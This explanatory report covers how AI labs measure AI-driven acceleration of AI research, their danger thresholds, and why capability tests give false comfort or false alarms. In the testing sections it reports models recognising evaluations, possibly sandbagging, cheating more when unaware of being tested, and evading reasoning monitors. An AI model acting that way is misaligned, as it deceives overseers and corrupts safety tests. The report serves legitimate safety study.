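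Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. If methods for dividing up the work improve as quickly as the number of researchers grows, the usual conclusion still holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, progress becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating. Trammell suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents to see when adding more stops helping.

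**The slowest part of the work limits overall progress.** Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if AI cuts the computing needed for that process to a hundredth, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts of this kind are likely, in which progress in one part of AI research sustains itself until another part holds it back. A measured R above 1 could therefore be real but short-lived. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't matter if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, so the dispute is about the speed of automation.

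Faster AI research also might not make AI better at anything else. Software is easy to test automatically, so AI might become very good at improving algorithms while getting better only slowly at work where success is a matter of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would still be dangerous if hacking were among the skills that improved quickly.

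**Capability has no measured scale.** Without one, "twice as capable" has no clear meaning, which may make it hard to say whether capability is accelerating. This is less of a problem for the loop as a whole than for its parts. Suppose Epoch AI doubled every score on its index. Each point would then add half as much to research productivity, but each doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points. The product of the two would be the same, so the threshold of 1 doesn't depend on the scale.

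The calculation still needs a measure of efficiency, which can at least be expressed in physical units as the computing required for a fixed result. But Tadepalli finds that published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of about ten. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24 percent for knowing all the other inputs together.

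## Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research

AI research would sustain itself if its reproduction number exceeded 1, so that each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size. Companies can already measure part of what goes into that number. They know how many researchers they employ and how much computing they use, and they can track how fast their models improve and estimate roughly how much more research gets done with AI's help. But nobody has directly measured what fraction of that benefit reaches the next model, or how quickly the easier ideas run out. Most published figures are about how much AI helps, and many of those are about code.

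### Anthropic's figures

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Anthropic also reported that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

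The code figures are counts, so they depend little on opinion, but Claude's share of the code becomes uninformative as it nears 100 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code in May and that output per engineer in the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level. By the third quarter, output per engineer had risen more than fivefold again, to 45 times the 2024 level, while Claude's share could rise by at most 20 percentage points. An engineer who still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024 would then be writing only about 2 percent of their total output by hand.

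The 26 percent figure depends on judgement, because Anthropic had its own models rate who led the work. A newer model may give more generous ratings, which would raise the share even if the work stayed the same. People could check for this by rating a sample themselves. Anthropic says outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor such measurements.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower, with good reason. Software developers in a 2025 METR trial believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

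Claude has improved much faster at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

To test judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, a score of 50 percent is well below human level.

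OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the AI agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

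### From code to research speed

A share of the work is different from a gain in speed. Suppose AI takes over 26 percent of the work and finishes it instantly, while people need as long as before for the rest. Then

greatest speed-up = 1 / (1 − share) = 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower if the AI-led work includes jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it wouldn't have spent that long on them.

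The share of code written by AI has the same problem as a measure. In 2025 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the result, worked out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code might mean for research. Assume that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard formula from economics then gives

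increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The researcher also needs computing power for experiments, and faster coding doesn't supply any. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing to the power 0.45. If the computing stays the same,

increase in the pace of research = 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

So eight times the code would make research a little less than twice as fast if each new line were as valuable as an old one, but it probably isn't. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. People may also write code because it has become fun. But AI surely gives some help outside coding. Kwa estimates that researchers are about 2.5 times as productive, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

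The same steps applied to the 45-fold increase make a researcher 6.7 times as productive and research 2.8 times as fast. But the 45-fold figure is much less informative about the speed of research than the eightfold one, because the result depends more on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as deciding what to test. For the eightfold increase, Kwa's estimate of a researcher's output stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 times its original level across a wide range of assumptions about this. For the 45-fold increase, the same assumptions give anything from 3.7 to 12 times the original output, and research between two and four times as fast.

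### Fourteen indicators

A company that wanted a better answer would need to measure more than code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators. Several of them cover more than one subject, but they fall roughly into four groups:

| What they capture | Indicators | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What AI could do | Scores on research tasks; trials that compare AI, people and mixed teams | Tests leave out long, vaguely defined projects |
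| How much companies use it | Staff surveys; AI's part in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; number and performance of researchers; uses of computing; computing's share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval | Each can change for reasons unrelated to automation |
| How fast AI improves | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed result | It doesn't identify the cause |
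| Whether people can still oversee the work | Planted sabotage, to see if anyone notices; tests for misbehaviour; defects in AI's work; real attempts to subvert research | Models may recognise a test or hide what they do |

The indicators are most useful together. If computing takes a growing share of research spending, AI may be replacing researchers, or the company may just be training larger models. Records of how much computing the company's own AI agents use would help distinguish the two. Likewise, if AI were playing a growing part in major decisions, that would be more worrying if defects in its work were also becoming more common.

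None of the 14 isolates the two least known terms of the self-improvement condition. A company could estimate the share of the benefit that reaches the next model by counting the AI-proposed improvements that survive testing and end up in a finished model, and measuring how much each one helps. To estimate how fast ideas get harder to find, it would have to know how quickly a research effort of constant size and quality slows down, and no leading company keeps its effort constant.

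Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that many of their indicators measure automation that has already happened. Scores on research tasks can provide earlier warning, but forecasts based on them are imprecise.

The last steps of automation are also easy to miss. In the formula above, increasing AI's share of the work by four percentage points raises the greatest possible speed-up from 1.25 to about 1.3 if the share starts at 20 percent, but from 20 to 100 if it starts at 95 percent. If people still do one task that limits the pace of the rest, such as choosing the direction of research, the indicators could show nearly complete automation while the pace of progress stays much the same. Automating that task could then speed up progress enormously but barely change the indicators.

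Most of these data come from the companies themselves, and some are commercially sensitive. Companies could understate automation because they fear that governments will intervene. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that outside organisations corroborate the figures, and that governments collect the most sensitive ones in confidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried this kind of outside check. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The approach had three main parts:

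1. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, including some that the company had not released, and compared this with an earlier period.
2. It checked whether something other than AI could explain the change, using data on training compute and staff numbers.
3. It estimated how much of the change came from AI, drawing on usage data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

For the first part, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which combines many tests. Since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

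Training compute was also growing, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

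This method is better than counting code because it starts with the result, faster improvement, and then looks for the cause. But it depends heavily on how improvement is measured, and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's older models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest.

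Outsiders can't check the most important step, deciding how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and said much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations.

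Even if the figure of two is right, it doesn't show that self-improvement sustains itself, because feedback with a reproduction number of only 0.5 can eventually double progress. To show that the reproduction number exceeds 1, METR would need evidence that the pace keeps rising without extra staff or computing power, and Anthropic was adding computing power in 2026.

### The companies' thresholds

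OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each defined how much AI help with AI research would count as dangerous. OpenAI has a High level and a Critical level above it. Google DeepMind has separate levels for acceleration and automation. The OpenAI and Google wording below comes from their 2025 policies, and Anthropic's comes from its 2026 policy.

| Threshold | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|
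| OpenAI, High | An impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
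| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost |
| Anthropic | Compressing "two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" |

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They call for safeguards once AI agents significantly automate AI development or significantly accelerate it. Either can happen without the other. AI could do nearly all the work while one slow human step kept the pace down, or it could double the pace while people still led most projects.

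None of the three companies reports a definite crossing of a threshold in the findings below. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the High level for self-improvement. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's levels as "not reached".

Anthropic's case is less clear. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than double. METR reviewed the report in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

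### How similar evidence leads to different answers

METR and Anthropic looked at much the same data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report that was worded less confidently than the public one. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

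A difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for any of these methods to detect. Companies and outside researchers disagree by much more than that about how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up research. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of research would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, as quoted in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The observed gain was the fourfold one from the staff survey, so doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold gain. Redwood guesses that fivefold would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eightfold. Kwa's calculation gives 3.5-fold.

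If the pace rises as some fixed power of productivity, as in Kwa's formula, each of these views gives a different reading of the same survey:

| Source of the conversion | Productivity gain needed to double the pace | Pace implied by a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5-fold | 2.1 times |
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8-fold | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | About 40-fold | 1.3 times |

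Anthropic had passed a factor of 2 in March 2026 by one conversion, but was far below it by its own. The 40-fold figure is hard to defend because it implies that AI which made every researcher ten times as productive would speed up progress by only about half. METR's later estimate also suggests that the pace of progress responds more strongly to productivity than the 40-fold figure implies.

The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic's wording compares the pace of AI progress with that of 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This speedup came before AI did much AI research. If the threshold measured only speed, a new training method could be enough to cross it.

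Anthropic avoids this problem by also considering the cause. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, it judged itself "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI. But this approach requires estimating AI's share of the speedup, which is also uncertain. Suppose METR is right that progress is twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. With METR's higher figure of 3, the multiplier would be about 2.1. Both multipliers are probably somewhat too low, since AI was already helping during the earlier period.

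Counting only AI's contribution can also hide rapid progress. Kwa considers a company whose computing grows eightfold in two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Under the formula with powers of 0.55 and 0.45, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling, which just reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's High threshold refers to an assistant comparable to a mid-career engineer, so people can also disagree about whether a given system is equivalent to that assistant. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, so OpenAI could consistently say that it had built the intern but had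 not reached the High level. However, several copies of an assistant that can do days of skilled work might well be as useful to a researcher as one good engineer. FutureSearch gave only a 43 percent chance that the announcement met the stricter criteria of a forecasting question, which required the system to be "autonomous".

FutureSearch also estimates an about 30 percent chance that Google will report crossing one of its own research thresholds by the end of 2027. That is a forecast of an announcement. Google's AI could become capable enough without any announcement if the company tested too late, used a cautious conversion like Anthropic's, or changed the definition first. Google could also announce a crossing early because it couldn't rule one out. To get the probability of the capability itself from this forecast, a reader would have to estimate how likely each of these cases is.

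## False comfort and false alarm

A company's report on whether a model has crossed a threshold is evidence about what the model can do. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test misses a real danger, how often it flags a harmless model, and how common the danger is.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 models and 50 of them, or 5 percent, are dangerous. The test detects 80 percent of the dangerous models, but it also gives an alarm for 10 percent of the harmless ones:

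| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All models | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are true, so a model that sets off the alarm has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. The test is fairly good, but most of its alarms are false because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1. A model that doesn't set off the alarm still has a 10 in 865 chance of being dangerous, or about 1 percent.

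If the test detects only 40 percent of the dangerous models, it catches 20 and misses 30. A model that sets off the alarm then has about a 17 percent chance of being dangerous, and one that doesn't has a 3.4 percent chance. The risk before any test was 5 percent, so a silent result lowers it by only about a third, whereas one from the better test lowered it by more than three quarters. The company would have trouble noticing the difference, because the number of silent results rises only from 865 to 885.

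The general rule for silence is

odds of danger after silence = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

The fraction on the right is 0.22 for the better test and 0.67 for the worse one. The odds before the test matter as much as the fraction, and they probably rise as models become more capable:

| Share of models that are dangerous | Detection rate | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after silence |
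|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 40% | 17% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 80% | 77% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 40% | 63% | 22% |

Nobody knows how often tests for dangerous AI capabilities give false comfort or false alarms. Doctors can usually find out later which patients were ill and calculate how often a test was wrong, but AI testers have hardly any models that everyone agrees are dangerous. They do know several ways a test can miss a danger.

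### Abilities that testers don't draw out

A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and time that testers give it, and an attacker may find a better way to use the model. Outside testers often have to work quickly, while attackers can keep trying for months after a release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received OpenAI's new model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

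Refusals are a common cause of low scores, because models can decline dangerous questions that they are able to answer. SecureBio did avoid this problem by also testing a version without biological safeguards, and it found mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump. In its own biology tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes. This gives an upper limit on what the model can do but causes more false alarms.

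### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and sometimes told the testers. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

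GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs, according to OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most such documents, discusses the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). He was worried that the model's scores had slipped slightly on one set of biology tests. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

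There is no direct evidence that this happened. SecureBio's results were also mixed, but this is only weakly reassuring, because a model that held back in OpenAI's tests could have done the same in SecureBio's. If one test detects 40 percent of dangerous models and flags nothing, the remaining risk is 3.4 percent. A second test with the same detection rate that also flags nothing would lower the risk to 2.3 percent if the two tests' misses were unrelated. If both tests miss the same models, the second adds almost nothing.

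A model's awareness of being tested also doesn't stop every test from detecting dangerous capabilities. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. Astra is also the first publicly released model that OpenAI has placed at its High level for self-improvement.

It is harder to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic looks for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity as well as in its words. It found that awareness had shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of tests, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. The tests would remain valid if a model recognised every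 one of them but still behaved exactly as it would elsewhere.

One small experiment did measure an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measured misbehaviour rather than ability, though sandbagging would distort an ability test in the same way.

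Suppose a test would catch 80 percent of dangerous models. If half of those models recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, the detection rate would fall to 40 percent, as in the example. It could fall further for the most capable models, which are probably the best at recognising tests and the most likely to be dangerous.

Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read this reasoning. Mowshowitz expects that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they also see the model's actions. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of its own tests in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautioning that "the absence of observed failures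 does not establish reliability across settings".

### Jumps between tests

Even an accurate test describes only the model tested, and the next model may be much better. Hacking is the clearest recent example. An attacker has to find a software flaw and then write an exploit that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

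*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, calls the same jump in the model's skill a "step-change" and gives it as a main reason for the limited release. A company that had used the trend to decide when it needed stronger safeguards would probably have added them months late.

Many people missed the jump after it happened. Some compared GPT-5.5's test results with those of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap became clear after testers examined the April version and researchers published harder tests.

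Biology could bring a similar surprise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1. In November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

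*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with the November decision but doubts the method behind it. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to write the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

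Mowshowitz sees only modest improvement in these results, but expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic mistakes. He is not convinced that the tests will give advance warning of this. His doubt is reasonable, because a new working method could improve the results without a new model to prompt another round of tests. For instance, if the model misjudges which ideas are new, its users could add a separate step to check.

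Mowshowitz also asks what score would have counted as reaching CB-2. Without an answer, outsiders can see the scores rising but can't tell how close they are to that threshold.

Self-improvement can cause false comfort without any jump, since a laboratory could pass the point where the process sustains itself before any acceleration shows.

### Harms that no threshold names

A company can test only for harms it has thought of. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI has begun to look for more general warning signs. In one exploratory test, a model has to invent new methods for predicting things such as how stable a protein is. OpenAI reasons that a scientifically creative model might open up routes to harm that are hard to anticipate. The test grades accuracy and novelty separately, but neither grade shows which harm to prepare for.

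Even when a threshold covers a danger, the tests may miss the most important part of it. Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that people worried most about Mythos's ability to find serious unknown flaws in important software, and that no good tests of this ability exist. A company could therefore have a threshold for hacking and still get no warning of that ability.

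Accidents sometimes reveal what planned tests missed. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those with aims their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour during hacking tests, which were meant to measure skill.

### An alarm that needed a comparison group

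False alarms often begin with a test that is easier than causing the harm. AI models had outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory methods, which raised concern that they could help beginners make viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but one had AI tools blocked, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone and without instruction, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included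 irrelevant ones.

The central tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, all steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
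| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no significant difference to completing the three tasks. The second row shows why the study needed a comparison group. More than two thirds of the beginners with AI learned to grow human cells, but so did more than half of those without it. If the team had studied only the first group, it could have credited the chatbot with that group's success. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

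The trial could itself give false comfort. Before it began, the researchers assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, slightly worse than the poor test in the example. People with AI also got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

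The participants may not have got the most out of the models. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, none of which the trial required.

The models are also old. Participants did most of the work with models available in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the best AI. The trial is good evidence that written tests overstated what beginners could do with AI in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out that a late-2026 model would help them much more.

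### Mythos in the headlines

Headlines cause false alarms when they leave out the conditions of a test, as with the replication "red line". Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (June 2026) described tests in which Mythos made a computer crash using 18 of 21 flaws in an operating system's core. It created eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. In tests on 18 security patches for the Firefox browser, it built eight working exploits.

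The Firefox flaws already had patches, although someone who read only the headline might think Mythos had discovered all these flaws. The result is still worrying because organisations take time to install patches and most attacks target known flaws. Axios also noted that some freely available models were finding bugs at a similar level.

UK AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step up and found that it could carry out attacks that would take professionals days. However, the institute gave the model explicit directions and access to deliberately vulnerable networks. A company's network may have defences that the tests lacked.

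Mythos may also have been much better at finding flaws, but this is less certain. Among 21 major organisations that Epoch AI examined, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Some of that increase may reflect greater spending rather than a more capable model, because Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of computing credits for the search at the same time. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget, and the public evidence doesn't include one.

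There is some evidence that older models would have done well. The startup AISLE says that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, but the maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already very good. The advantage of Mythos may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, both of which save people time.

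Wiblin thinks there is about an even chance that people overstated the model's abilities, and argues that the size of the jump shouldn't decide how society responds. If several models can already find serious flaws, the danger is real even though an announcement that only the newest model can find them is wrong.

### Whether people stop listening

About 70 percent of the example test's alarms would be false. People tolerate a similar rate in US tornado warnings, roughly three quarters of which are false alarms. Research is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore the warnings. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared almost two decades of US tornadoes and found more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher share of false alarms. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern US, the false-alarm rate in people's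 home counties did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they are.

Hospitals provide stronger evidence of the effect. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that the nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when their patients' monitors had given more needless alarms in the previous two hours. Nurses find out almost at once that an alarm was needless, while many residents don't know how often tornado warnings are wrong. False alarms may therefore do the most damage when people can see that they were false.

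Warnings about AI are much rarer than hospital alarms, but the officials and security staff who have to respond are likely to remember them. They will often struggle to tell which warnings were false. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, apparently as good as Mythos at hacking, and that no catastrophe followed. But the comparison relied partly on the early version of Mythos, and Anthropic restricted access to the stronger version while organisations used it to repair their software. If those repairs prevented attacks, the warning was useful, but it would look like a false alarm to anyone counting attacks.

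## Setting a tripwire when both errors are costly

No test will prevent both missed dangers and false alarms, but AI companies can decide in advance how sure they need to be before they act and what action they will take.

### If-then commitments

Several companies have tried to set tripwires with if-then commitments, which usually include a promise to delay a model if its safeguards aren't ready. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives an example. If a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer could release it only in ways that reliably kept a determined user from getting that advice, and would have to store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it, so it would probably have to pause development once warning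 signs appeared.

People can support such a promise even if they disagree about how close the danger is. Those who think the ability will arrive soon will expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive will expect little more than regular tests.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea. In his 2024 sketch of possible tripwires, Karnofsky proposed that a good one should meet five criteria:

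1. There is a plausible account of how the ability would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Keeping the risk low could take safeguards that are expensive or slow to prepare.
3. Without those safeguards, the damage could be very high. He looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
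5. The ability might emerge fairly soon.

Only expensive safeguards need a tripwire, because a developer can adopt a cheap one as soon as a risk seems at all plausible. The damage criterion rules out some real harms. For example, AI could help criminals commit fraud, but banks would probably respond to the early cases before the losses became enormous.

Karnofsky offered six candidates, and these four show how much they differ:

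| Ability | Possible damage | A demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert to a chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars, judging by COVID-19 | Non-experts with and without AI attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Finding serious software flaws much faster | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year | Security researchers see whether AI greatly increases the number they find |
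| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Hard to express in money | Campaign experts use AI to try to beat the lowest known cost per changed vote |
| Automating AI research | Speculative, but possibly extreme | AI does the real work of research teams |

Karnofsky included AI research partly because it could set off a feedback loop, and partly as an early sign of other abilities. Developers deliberately train models to do AI research, experiments give quick results, and the work needs little physical presence. AI should therefore become good at it before it becomes good at research in fields such as robotics or surveillance. He thinks the value of this early sign could alone justify giving such tests priority, even if the feedback loop turned out to be harmless.

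The argument predicts which ability comes first but not how long the gap will be. It also doesn't apply to hacking, for which Karnofsky has separate tripwires. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its top level for hacking when the model had reached only the lower of two levels for self-improvement.

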